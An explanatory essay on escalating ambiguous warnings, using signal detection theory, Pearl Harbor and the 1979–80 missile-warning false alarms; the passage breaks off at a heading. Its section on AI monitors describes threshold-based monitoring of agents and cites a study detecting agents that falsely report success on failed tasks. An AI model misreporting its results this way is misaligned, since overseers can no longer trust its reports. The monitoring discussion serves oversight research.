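# How ambiguous warnings reach decision-makers, and how AI companies escalate reports of anomalous behaviour

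## The decision to pass on a warning

Escalation means passing a warning to someone with more authority to act on it, inside or outside an organisation. Armies, hospitals, space agencies and AI companies all rely on it, because whoever first notices a problem can seldom fix it alone. For example, a technician who sees a damaged part cannot cancel the launch. But most warnings turn out to be false alarms, and senior people have time for only a few, so someone below them has to choose which to pass on, often with little evidence.

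Signal detection theory is the usual mathematical treatment of the decision to pass on a warning. *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory* (Scurich, John and Burns) traces the theory from radar in the Second World War to its later use in medicine, engineering and forensic science. *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance* (McClelland, 2011) explains it for intelligence analysts, who face a similar decision.

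### Sensitivity and threshold

In signal detection theory, signal is the evidence that real dangers leave, and noise is the evidence that harmless events leave. The two can look much the same, and a reviewer who reads a report has to decide whether to escalate it. Escalating a real danger is a hit, and failing to escalate one is a miss. Escalating something harmless is a false alarm, and not escalating it is a correct rejection.

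Take an organisation that receives 10,000 reports a year, 10 of which concern a real danger. A single reviewer reads them all. She escalates 90% of the real ones (her hit rate) and 5% of the harmless ones (her false-alarm rate). Suppose she scores each report for how alarming it looks. Harmless reports cluster around a low score and real ones around a higher score, but each group spreads out in a bell curve, and the two curves overlap. She picks a score and escalates everything above it. That score is her threshold, which textbooks also call the criterion. The gap between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations, is her sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"):

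d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so her d′ is about 2.9, which is very good. Scurich and colleagues list published values of 0.8 for eyewitnesses identifying faces, 1.0 for tornado forecasts and 2.0 for the PSA blood test for prostate cancer, and note that values of 3 or more are rare.

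If she worries about missing something, she can lower her threshold, but the curves stay where they are, so she will escalate more harmless reports along with the extra real ones. The table shows the same reviewer, with the same d′, at four thresholds, assuming that the two curves have equal widths. Predictive value is the share of escalated warnings that turn out to be real.

| Real dangers escalated, of 10 | Harmless reports escalated, of 9,990 | Predictive value |
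|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 2,740 | 0.4% |
| 9 | 500 | 1.8% |
| 7.5 | 121 | 6% |
| 5 | 17 | 23% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots hit rate against false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves the reviewer along her curve, and only better sensitivity moves her to a higher one. McClelland argues that no point on a given curve is more accurate than another, and that the points differ in whether the reviewer is more worried about misses or false alarms.

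That fear can shift after a bad experience. McClelland gives the example of two naval disasters in the Persian Gulf. In May 1987 the crew of the USS Stark did not treat an approaching Iraqi jet as hostile, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. In July 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had taken for a fighter, killing 290 civilians. McClelland thinks the first error probably made commanders readier to fire. Two events cannot establish that, but he also cites laboratory experiments in which people move their thresholds when the consequences of the two kinds of error change.

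A shift in threshold can easily be mistaken for an improvement. In *The More the Better?*, Liu (2026) had language models (AI systems that read and write text) check 300 credit memos against six requirements. Splitting the requirements among three copies of a model, instead of giving them all to one, caught more defects on three of the four models but raised more false alarms on all four. Accuracy, with missed defects and false alarms weighted equally, changed by 0.02 or less. Liu considers this consistent with a lower threshold and unchanged sensitivity, but does not claim to have proved it. A threshold can also shift unintentionally. According to *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026), AI verifiers raised fewer false alarms after reading a record of an earlier audit and repair, in all 15 combinations of model and wording, with no detectable gain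 in discrimination.

The d′ formula helps sort such cases. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham, Lail and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI methods for spotting omissions in real clinical notes. The methods flagged 30%, 52% and 85% of the notes with omissions, and 10%, 22% and 44% of the notes without known omissions. These rates give a d′ of about 0.8 for each of the first two methods and 1.2 for the third. So most of the increase from 30% to 52% comes from a lower threshold, while the third method is both more sensitive and more lenient.

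### Where to put the threshold

Let p be the probability that a report concerns a real danger, C_fa the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. Escalating risks a false alarm, at an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fa. Staying quiet risks a miss, at an expected cost of p × C_miss. Escalation is the cheaper choice when

p > C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for passing on a report is a 1% chance that the problem is real. A reviewer who follows this rule will rightly pass on reports she knows are 98% likely to be harmless.

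Nobody reads p directly off a report, so it helps to separate the evidence in the report from the base rate, the share of all reports that involve a real danger before anyone weighs the particulars. The same rule then becomes a condition on the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence would be if the danger were real, divided by how probable it would be if the cause were harmless. Escalate when

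likelihood ratio > (C_fa / C_miss) × (1 − base rate) / base rate

In the example, the right-hand side is 1/99 × 999, or about 10, so the evidence must be about ten times as likely if the danger is real as if the explanation is harmless.

The reviewer who passes 5% of harmless reports is more lenient than that. The weakest reports she lets through have a likelihood ratio of only 1.7, which means a 0.17% chance of being real. Her threshold would suit an organisation that thought a miss about 590 times as bad as a false alarm. At a ratio of 99 she should tighten up to the third row of the table, with 7.5 real dangers and 121 false alarms. Counting each miss as 99 and each false alarm as 1, that change cuts the yearly cost of her errors from 599 to 369, even though she now misses more. (Her predictive value of 1.8% might seem to clear the 1% bar already, but it is an average in which the glaring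 cases prop up the marginal ones.)

The rule works only if her probability estimate is accurate. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) uses a similar calculation for an AI system that must either act on its own judgement or refer the matter to a human. The paper's proof of a single best threshold assumes that the system's confidence matches its accuracy. An overconfident system refers too few cases, as it would if its threshold had been moved.

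A less burdensome response also justifies a lower threshold. If the first step is asking a colleague to take a second look, at a tenth of the burden of a full alert, the break-even probability falls from 1% to about 0.1%. This is the reasoning behind graded escalation, a series of levels, each with its own threshold and limited response.

### Why most escalated warnings are false

The original reviewer, who passes on 90% of real dangers and 5% of harmless reports, sends up 9 real dangers and about 500 harmless reports a year. The person above her receives roughly ten warnings a week, of which one is real about every six weeks. Most of the warnings are harmless even though nothing has gone wrong, because harmless reports outnumber real ones by 999 to 1 and even a small fraction of them is far more than the number of real dangers.

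McClelland illustrates this with a drug test that catches 95% of users and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. In a firm of 1,000 people with 20 users, 68 people test positive and 19 of them (28%) are users. In the reviewer example, less than 2% of escalated warnings are real because real dangers are twenty times rarer than drug users are in the firm. For at least half of her escalated warnings to be real, the reviewer would have to pass on fewer than one in a thousand harmless reports while still catching nine of the ten dangers.

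People who receive mostly false alarms may stop responding. *Warning Systems in Risk Management* (Paté-Cornell, 1986) includes this effect in its model of alarms as the memory of past alerts. But a high predictive value may only mean that the threshold is too strict, given the harm that missed warnings and false alarms would each cause.

### Several reviewers

Large organisations rarely let one reader decide whether to pass on a warning. A report may go from an employee to a manager, then to a department head, then to the chief executive, and each can stop it. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) analyses how such structures affect errors. It compares a hierarchy, where a proposal needs approval at each level, with a polyarchy, where any one unit can approve it independently. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extends the comparison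 to any number of levels and to committees in which a minimum number of members must agree. Both papers are about investment projects, but the same calculations apply to warnings if "approve" means "escalate".

If a report must pass three independent reviewers in turn, and each passes 80% of real reports and 10% of harmless ones, about 51% of real reports (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and 0.1% of harmless ones (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) reach the decision-maker. If any one of the three can send a report to the decision-maker alone, a real report is lost only when all three reject it, so just 0.8% are lost, but 27% of harmless reports get through.

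| Arrangement | Real dangers reaching the top, of 10 | Harmless reports reaching the top | Readings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 8 | 999 | 10,000 |
| Three in series | 5.1 | 10 | 11,100 |
| Any two of three | 9 | 280 | 30,000 |
| Any one of three | 9.9 | 2,707 | 27,100 |

No single reviewer in the chain drops more than one real report in five, but together they stop almost half of the real reports from reaching the top. A third of the reports that do reach the top are real, and the chain requires barely more reading than a single reviewer would do, because later reviewers see only what earlier ones passed. Sah and Stiglitz put this effort of evaluation at the centre of their analysis. The best arrangement depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. With these numbers, the chain causes the least harm from errors if a miss is less than about 70 times as bad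 as a false alarm, and the two-of-three committee does from there to about 2,500 times. Beyond that, one reviewer's approval should be enough to pass a report on.

The threshold for passing on a report should depend on the reviewer's position in the chain. Only about 106 reports reach the third reviewer, and 6 of them are real. A report that this reviewer rejects still has a 1.4% chance of being real, which is above the 1% threshold for a cost ratio of 99. At that ratio, the organisation would do better to remove the third reviewer or have them stop only plainly harmless reports. *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) describes the choice between a polyarchy and a hierarchy as one between a second chance and a second hurdle, and shows that in general a reviewer should be stricter in a polyarchy, since nobody else will check what she approves.

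Sah and Stiglitz also assume that each member passes on only yes or no. Many approval chains work roughly this way, which wastes information. Three reviewers who pooled their full scores could catch nine real dangers with about 80 false alarms, instead of the committee's 280.

These results assume that the three people judge each report independently. If they read the same summary and reason in the same way, they always agree, and every arrangement in the table gives the same result as the first row, with 8 real dangers and 999 false alarms. Requiring all three approvals in a chain then removes no more false alarms, and the open door catches no more real dangers. Decision-makers at the top also misread the reports they receive, because a report with three approvals has a 34% chance of being real if the approvals are independent, but only a 0.8% chance if all three repeat the same judgement.

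Repeated judgements are easy to collect from AI reviewers, and they give an idea of how far real cases fall short of independence. In Liu's test, one model, Claude Haiku 5.5, caught 82.5% of defects in a single reading. When a flag from any of three readings counted, it caught 92.9%; independent errors would have given over 99%. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested majority voting over repeated judgements by a single model. Voting brought accuracy close to perfect on items the model usually judged correctly. On the fifth of items it usually got wrong, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to zero with nine.

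A panel of different judges can also fail by outvoting a judge that is right. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines 27 cases in which a panel of three AI judges took a side although the evidence conflicted. In 14 of them, all three judges made the same error. In the other 13, one judge detected the conflict but was outvoted. More independent judges might have helped with the unanimous errors, but the split decisions needed a rule for passing on a single judge's dissent.

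### Precursors as imperfect signals

Accidents are rare, so an organisation that waits for them learns slowly. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) defines precursors broadly, as the conditions, events and sequences that precede and lead up to accidents. They include near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. According to the report, if the threshold for reporting is high, dangerous events that nobody anticipated go unreported, but if it is low, there are so many false alarms that staff conclude the system has little value. It recommends that even a system with a high threshold include a way to report severe precursors of a new kind.

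Paté-Cornell, who gave a keynote address at the workshop behind that report, treats each precursor as an imperfect detector with its own rates of false positives and false negatives. An analyst starts from the base rate of the accident and updates the probability by Bayes' rule as signals arrive. Paté-Cornell, in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, shows how much depends on choosing the right thing to count. In 1990 she and Paul Fischbeck estimated for NASA that failures of the space shuttle's heat-shield tiles would destroy about one flight in 1,000. They had looked at tiles that technicians had found to be poorly bonded, though still in place. NASA thought the figure too high and had a contractor redo the analysis with a different precursor, tiles actually lost in flight. Only one tile had come off in 68 flights, and the estimate fell to one in 3,000. Two more losses later pushed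 it back to about one in 1,000. The contractor's precursor had almost no false positives, but it was so rare that a few quiet years looked like safety. (The shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003 after debris had damaged its heat shield, though the first damage was apparently to the wing's carbon edge, which her study had not generally examined.)

Paté-Cornell's threshold must also leave enough time to act. A smoke alarm that sounds only when the room is full of smoke makes few false alarms, but it sounds too late to save anyone. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018) model this as a repeated decision. In each period, the analyst can alert her superior or wait for another signal. Waiting improves the evidence but leaves less time to respond. Their model also addresses the problem of false independence by counting dependent sources as one.

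A signal that someone observes in time may still never reach a person who can act on it. Lakats and Paté-Cornell (2004), in *Organizational warning systems*, therefore optimise the whole path: what to monitor, how to filter it, whom to tell, and what that person can do given how far the system has already deteriorated. In her keynote paper, Paté-Cornell asks who in any such system has the power to stop a signal from going further.

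### Limits of the theory

The formula needs values for how bad a false alarm is and how bad a miss is, and people disagree about both. Scurich and colleagues call the acceptable trade-off "an inherently subjective value judgment", and Paté-Cornell agrees that every filter needs one. The two errors also often harm different people. An unnecessary evacuation burdens a whole city, while a miss may kill a few of its residents. Fixing an acceptable rate for one error and accepting whatever rate follows for the other still involves a value judgement, but makes it harder to see. With a d′ of 1, holding one error to 1% leaves the other at about 90%.

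Estimates of the base rate, the share of reports that are real, are often little better than guesses. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, passing on a report requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 when one report in 1,000 is real, about 100 when it is one in 10,000, and 1 when it is one in 100. Two honest managers whose estimates differ tenfold will therefore treat the same report quite differently. Records do not easily settle the base rate, because organisations investigate the reports they escalate and file the rest. They discover a miss when something goes seriously wrong. The base rate also affects the results of testing any new procedure. In Liu's memos, 37% of the checks involved a defect, and dividing the work was worthwhile once a miss was about as bad as a false alarm. If 2% of the checks involved a defect, a miss would have to be 11 to 38 times as bad.

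The theory also barely covers people who see the danger and keep quiet. Sah and Stiglitz assume that everyone in the organisation has the same objectives. Blum and Paté-Cornell assume that the analyst has adopted her superior's preferences, and they suggest further study of cases where she hasn't. An employee may also consider the consequences for herself. A false alarm may embarrass her, while no one may ever trace a miss to her. If she minds the two equally, she will escalate only when she thinks the chance of real danger is at least 50%. At that threshold, the reviewer with a d′ of 2.9 would escalate fewer than two of the ten real dangers, even though she can still distinguish them from false alarms just as well. Fear of blame can also make people escalate more. McClelland thinks American terrorism analysts have learned that missing an attack is far worse for them than raising a false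 alarm.

Anonymity makes speaking up less risky, but many incidents still go unreported. Australian anaesthetists have an anonymous system for reporting problems during operations, which Paté-Cornell counts as a success. Yet by her figures, doctors reported 10% of incidents for most types and 20% for one. Any threshold for passing warnings further up applies only to the incidents that someone was willing to report.

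### AI models, agents and monitors

An AI model is a program that has learned from data how to produce text, code or other output. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by using software tools, often over many steps. Developers run evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, and they sometimes encounter anomalous behaviour, which they did not intend or expect and cannot yet explain. Because agents act faster than people can read, companies also use monitors, which are automated systems that read a model's inputs, reasoning or actions and flag some of them for review. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a simple design in which a monitor scores each step and raises an alarm the first time the score crosses a single threshold. The system can then halt, call a stronger checker or bring in a human. The base-rate problem is severe because agents take so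 many actions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a false-alarm rate of 1% means 10,000 false alarms in every million harmless actions. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested a detector for agents that report success on tasks they have failed. Flagging the most suspicious 10% of runs found 72% of those cases, and half of the flags were false. Those figures imply that about 7% of all runs were false successes, about seventy times the base rate in the example of the 10,000 reports.

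## Pearl Harbor, 1941

On 7 December 1941, aircraft from Japanese carriers attacked the US Pacific Fleet at its Pearl Harbor base on the Hawaiian island of Oahu. *Attack on Pearl Harbor*, from the National Archives, lists 3,435 American casualties, with 188 planes and eight battleships lost or badly damaged. The first bombs fell at about 7:55 a.m. In the hour before, a Navy ship and an Army radar station had each sent in a warning, but neither led to an alert. Several official inquiries later took evidence on both warnings, including the Commission appointed by the President (1942) and the Navy Court of Inquiry (1944).

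### The destroyer Ward

Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet, thought a surprise attack by Japan would most likely come from submarines. According to the Navy Court of Inquiry, he exceeded his orders from Washington by telling his ships to sink any unidentified submarine they found in Hawaiian waters. The destroyer Ward, under William Outerbridge, was patrolling the harbour entrance the night before the attack.

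Neither ship reported the first sighting to shore. At 3:50 a.m. the crew of a minesweeper, the Condor, saw what looked like a submarine in the approach channel and signalled the Ward by flashing light. Outerbridge searched for about an hour, in the wrong direction, and found nothing. In his testimony to a later inquiry, *Submarine Contacts Outside Pearl Harbor, December 7th, 1941*, he said he did not report the sighting because the Condor's captain had not reported it either, so he supposed that the captain did not really believe it. Outerbridge thought that the captain had since died in action, so the captain's own account is missing. At 4:58 the harbour's anti-torpedo net opened for two minesweepers, and it stayed open until 8:40. A small submarine entered, probably at about 7:00.

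At 6:37 the officer on watch called Outerbridge to the bridge. A conning tower was moving towards the harbour behind an American ship that was towing a barge. Kimmel's order allowed Outerbridge to attack without asking permission. At 6:45 the Ward opened fire with its guns, hit the submarine at the waterline and dropped depth charges. Outerbridge's first radio message mentioned only the depth charges. He then worried that people ashore would think he had bombed a whale, so at 6:53 he sent a second message, reporting that the Ward had "attacked, fired upon, and dropped depth charges on a submarine" (U.S. Navy, *USS Ward, Report of Pearl Harbor Attack*, 1941). The mention of gunfire implied that the crew had seen something on the surface.

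The message reached the naval base's watch officer at 7:12, and he told his chief of staff. They sent the standby destroyer, the Monaghan, to investigate but issued no alert. Rear Admiral Claude Bloch, who commanded the naval district, also received the report. Navy Secretary Frank Knox told the President that month that Bloch had wondered whether an attack was starting but had dismissed the thought because of earlier submarine reports. The limited response was of some use, since the Monaghan helped to sink a submarine inside the harbour. But Time's *Pearl Harbor Report* noted, when the inquiries' findings came out, that the Navy had not told General Walter Short, whose Army forces were responsible for defending the base.

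Bloch had reason to be sceptical of submarine reports. Even in the ten days from the attack, when the enemy was known to be nearby, the Ward's crew depth-charged eighteen contacts and never saw another submarine. But a visible conning tower with a shell through it is far better evidence of a submarine than a sonar echo. Bloch seems to have judged the report by the usual reliability of submarine contacts and given too little weight to the sighting and the hit.

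He also had to judge what a real submarine would mean. The Navy Court of Inquiry held that a single submarine off Oahu did not indicate an imminent air attack, while Time called the sinking a sure sign that an attack was coming. The fleet's own security order of October 1941 was closer to Time's view. It was based on the assumption that a declaration of war might follow a surprise attack on ships in the harbour, a submarine attack outside it, or both. Outerbridge did not connect the submarine with an air attack, and when the bombs began to fall he took the noise for blasting on a new road.

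### The Opana radar station

Short had ordered the Army's mobile radar stations to operate from 4 to 7 a.m. each day, the hours around dawn when an attack was most likely. At Opana, on the northern tip of the island, Privates Joseph Lockard and George Elliott kept their set on longer because the truck taking them to breakfast was late and Elliott needed practice. Just after 7:00 they picked up a very large flight of aircraft about 136 miles to the north. Lockard checked the equipment, and the two men debated whether to tell anyone, according to Elliott's testimony, quoted in Monmouth Timeline.

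The radar operators at Opana telephoned the Army's information center at 7:15, according to the Navy Court, or 7:20, according to the President's commission. The staff who plotted aircraft positions had just left, according to the National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar Site*. Only Private Joseph McDonald, who operated the switchboard, and Lieutenant Kermit Tyler were still on duty. Tyler was a pilot who was there as an observer. He had been there once before and had received no training for the job. Lockard told Tyler that this was the largest flight he had ever seen on the radar, and Tyler told him not to worry about it.

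Tyler had good reason to think the planes were harmless. He had heard indirectly that American B-17 bombers were flying in from California. On his way to work at 4 a.m., he had also heard a local radio station playing music through the night, which it did to guide incoming bombers. The Star-Advertiser quotes him as saying that the Army had also been on alert about a week before and had called it off. The B-17s did arrive, during the attack. Knox's early report stated that Tyler was expecting planes from the carrier Enterprise, but the later inquiry concluded that he was expecting the B-17s. Lockard and Elliott kept tracking the flight they had reported until they lost it 20 miles from Oahu.

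Knox believed that proper handling of this report would have prevented most of the damage. The Navy Court of Inquiry thought this much less likely. For the warning to help, someone would have had to identify the planes as hostile, tell a senior commander and spread the word, but the information center had no means of telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Nobody identified the planes until the markings on their wings were visible. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) uses Pearl Harbor to argue against plans that depend on such certainty. Tyler's superiors did not need to know whose planes these were to man the guns. They had at most 40 minutes, which was probably enough time to do that but not much else.

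By 7:20 the two warnings were in separate organisations, and no commander had both. Suppose, for illustration, that an air attack that morning had seemed a 1-in-10,000 chance, and that each report was ten times as likely if an attack was coming as if it was not. Either report alone would raise the chance to about 1 in 1,000. Both together would raise it to about 1 in 100 if their harmless explanations were independent, and those explanations, whales and B-17s, had little to do with each other. At roughly that chance, an alert becomes worthwhile if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The Navy had intended to post officers to the information center but had not yet chosen them. The President's commission also found that, without asking, Short assumed the Navy was flying long-range patrols and Kimmel assumed the Army's radar was fully operating.

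### Wohlstetter on signals and noise

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter argued that the United States had relevant information about the attack, but that these signals were buried in a much larger amount of noise, some of it pointing to other targets. According to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, other intelligence had suggested that Japan might strike Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, and earlier false alarms had lowered America's guard. American planners found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win. Wohlstetter also argued that once people know which disaster happened, they can pick out the signals that pointed to it, but that beforehand the same signals fitted several other explanations.

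In January 1941 the American ambassador in Tokyo passed on a rumour that Japan was planning a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor. His embassy discounted it because people would be unlikely to talk openly about a real plan, and the Navy Department told Kimmel that it did not believe the rumour. On 27 November the Department sent Kimmel what it called a war warning, but this named the Philippines, the Thai or Kra Peninsula and Borneo as likely targets. Readers who know that Japan attacked Pearl Harbor notice the rumour and overlook the other targets named in the warning.

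Her account fits the Ward's report well, since Bloch weighed it against a history of doubtful submarine contacts. It fits Opana less well, because Tyler did not have many conflicting messages to sort through. The stations were supposed to have shut down, and the National WWII Museum's *Kermit Tyler* explains that the center's crew expected no calls in that last hour. Tyler did not pass the report on because he had one plausible explanation for it, which he had neither the training nor the equipment to test.

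### Fischhoff's hindsight experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested Wohlstetter's claim about hindsight in the 1970s. He recalls in *Judgment and Decision Making* that her book strongly influenced him. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, describes three experiments. In the first, people read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a conflict in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and gave the probability of each of four outcomes. One group learned nothing about the result. Each of four other groups read that a different one of the outcomes had actually happened, so most of them had been misinformed. For the Gurkha conflict, the average answers were:

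| Outcome | Probability given by people told no outcome | Probability given by people told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Telling people that an event had happened made it seem 15 to 23 percentage points more likely to them, whether or not it had really happened. It also changed which facts in the account they considered relevant, much as Wohlstetter would have predicted. In the second experiment, people who knew the outcome tried to answer as if they did not, and in the third they estimated how others had answered without knowing it. Both times they overestimated how much could have been foreseen. They were largely unaware that the outcome had influenced them, so an investigator cannot avoid the effect simply by deciding to ignore the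 outcome.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replication studies, lists three later attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work, two of which failed. The successful one, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 people. Seda and colleagues reported a failure in 2025 and concluded that the original had low replicability. Even at their original size, the effects are too small to turn a remote possibility into a certainty. Fischhoff's readers also spent minutes on an obscure war, whereas the Pearl Harbor inquiries spent months on evidence about a national disaster.

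Hindsight may have affected the witnesses too. Outerbridge thought at the time that the Condor's crew might have seen a buoy, but when he testified he was convinced they had seen a submarine. He had since been inside a captured Japanese midget submarine, so part of his change of mind was ordinary learning, which Fischhoff distinguishes from hindsight bias.

Documents written before the attack are a better test of what was foreseeable. In January 1941 the Secretary of the Navy ranked bombing from the air first and submarines fourth among the dangers to the fleet at Pearl Harbor, and both Kimmel and Short received copies. When Kimmel testified in 1944 that he had no reason to expect an air attack, the Army's own inquiry replied in *Critical Period* that his agreements with the Army treated one as the principal concern. That criticism doesn't depend on hindsight, because the agreements predated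 the attack. Yet by December both commanders, despite having planned for an air attack, put the chance of one at practically nil.

### Whether such failures can be prevented

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that intelligence failures are inevitable because many of their causes are dilemmas with no solution. Reforms that reduce misses add false alarms, which make people respond less to later warnings. Assuming the worst about every ambiguous sign is expensive and may provoke the other side. An official devil's advocate soon becomes a ritual that leaders discount, and hearing more opinions takes time they don't have. Even a correct warning can discredit the analyst who gives it, if the attacker notices the defender's precautions and calls off the attack.

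Kimmel faced this trade-off over air patrols. The Navy Court of Inquiry calculated that searching the full circle around Oahu to 700 miles every day would have taken 180 to 270 planes, including those at rest. The Navy had 69 patrol planes there, and using them this way would have stopped the fleet's training and worn out the crews within days. The court thought Kimmel was right to wait for better information. Admiral Ernest King, by then head of the Navy, disagreed. According to Time, he thought Kimmel could have kept up some long-distance patrols even with 69 planes. A partial search would have left gaps, but it was a middle course between full readiness and none.

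Blum and Paté-Cornell apply their model of repeated warnings to Pearl Harbor and attribute the failure to a more specific cause, faulty analysis of the Japanese carriers' radio silence. Naval intelligence in Hawaii had no sign that most of the carriers were at sea and concluded that they were in home ports. But a fleet on its way to a surprise attack would also keep silent. Blum and Paté-Cornell calculate that the silence carried considerable information, and that even a low probability of attack mattered given the possible losses.

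In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, the political scientist Dahl (2013) compared failures with successes, which Wohlstetter's study of a single disaster could not do. He concluded that precise information about a particular attack and leaders willing to act on it matter more than better analysis and more imagination. His contrasting case is the Battle of Midway in June 1942, when American commanders took warnings of a carrier attack seriously and surprised the Japanese fleet. Like Dahl, Betts put more blame on leaders who dismiss correct warnings than on analysts who miss the evidence, but the two differ over how much can be done about it.

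Dahl's explanation fits the Ward's report best. The report gave the place and time of the gunfire, and it reached an admiral who considered the right possibility but rejected it. The Opana report was nearly as precise, but it stopped with a trainee, so no leader had a chance to be receptive. Betts's dilemmas help explain why Oahu was not on full alert that Sunday, but they explain much less of what happened in the information center. Training Tyler, posting a naval officer beside him and tracking friendly flights would have made it easier to tell real attacks from harmless arrivals without adding false alarms. Two naval and six Army officers had met on 24 November to list the center's deficiencies and agree on remedies, but those remedies had not taken effect when the attack came thirteen days later.

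## False alarms in nuclear missile warning, 1979 to 1983

By the late 1970s, the US missile warning system had most of what the information center on Oahu had lacked: trained officers on duty at all hours, several kinds of sensor, and direct lines between the commands that would have to act. Yet false warnings of an attack led senior commanders to confer by telephone four times between October 1979 and June 1980. Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated these alerts for the Senate, and their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, describes how the system handled doubtful signals.

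### Three levels of conference

Infrared satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor soon after launch, and ground radars then tracked the missile. Because the two relied on different physical effects, something that caused a false reading in a satellite was unlikely to cause one in a radar. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), in Colorado, received all the data and sent its analysis to three other command posts: the Pentagon's National Military Command Center, a backup in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers. These three also received readings directly from the satellites and from the main radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles, so they could check NORAD's analysis against those readings.

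A missile launched from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one launched from a submarine could take much less. When a signal looked like a launch, the four command posts held a conference call at one of three levels. The counts of these calls cover January 1979 to June 1980.

| Conference | Who joined | What they could do | Number held |
|---|---|---|---|
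| Missile display, routine | Duty officers at the four posts | Compare the sensors; NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | The same | The same | 147 |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Take first steps to help forces survive, such as launching airborne command posts | 4 |
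| Missile attack | The President and all senior personnel | Decide whether to retaliate | 0 |

About 4% of the display conferences concerned a possible threat. There was roughly one threat assessment conference for every 37 of these possible-threat conferences, or one for every 960 display conferences of any kind. According to a White House notification table from February 1977, published by the National Security Archive, a threat assessment conference was to become a missile attack conference, the top level, as soon as NORAD had medium or high confidence in an attack. The national security adviser would then join, and the President would join when the senior participant asked for him.

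Two of the four threat assessment conferences began with real objects. On 3 October 1979 a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took the call at four in the morning and wondered how to spend the four or five minutes left. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union test-fired four submarine missiles. Odom told Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that the area one of them might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The other two conferences began with faults in NORAD's computers. NORAD thought such faults occurred two or three times a year, but nobody kept a record of them before June 1980.

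SAC had a separate procedure with a much lower threshold. Its duty controller could order bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines without waiting for any conference. Defense Secretary Harold Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, explained to President Carter that SAC had once kept armed bombers in the air but now kept them on the ground, so it had to raise their alert on any sign of missiles, however unlikely. This is an example of graded escalation, because starting the engines is a minor step that is easy to undo, while a few minutes' delay could lose the bombers.

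### The test scenario of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979 a test scenario entered NORAD's live system, and the screens showed a mass Soviet attack, with more than 200 missiles from submarines alone. NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the warning was false. The same picture went automatically to the other command posts, and the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference.

*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded Brown's account of what followed. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. The conference dismissed the attack less than six minutes after the first alarm, or after eight minutes according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. By then, ten fighters and the aircraft from which the President would direct a nuclear war had taken off or were about to.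 The President was not aboard. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert, but the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, describes missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their planes. Brown wrote his secret memo in the month of the alarm, which makes it more credible, though he was also defending his department.

The best-known story about that day comes from a memoir by Robert Gates, later defense secretary. He wrote that a call woke Brzezinski at three in the morning with news of 250 missiles, a second call raised the number to 2,200, and Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when a third call cancelled the warning. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski, and the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes the passage. The story is hard to fit into the day's timeline, because all three calls would have to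 fall within Brown's six minutes.

NORAD's commander reported that after four months of tests, investigators could not reproduce the exact failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it (Hartinger, 1980). Newspapers blamed the failure on someone loading the wrong tape. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request failed for lack of funds.

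### The failed chip of June 1980

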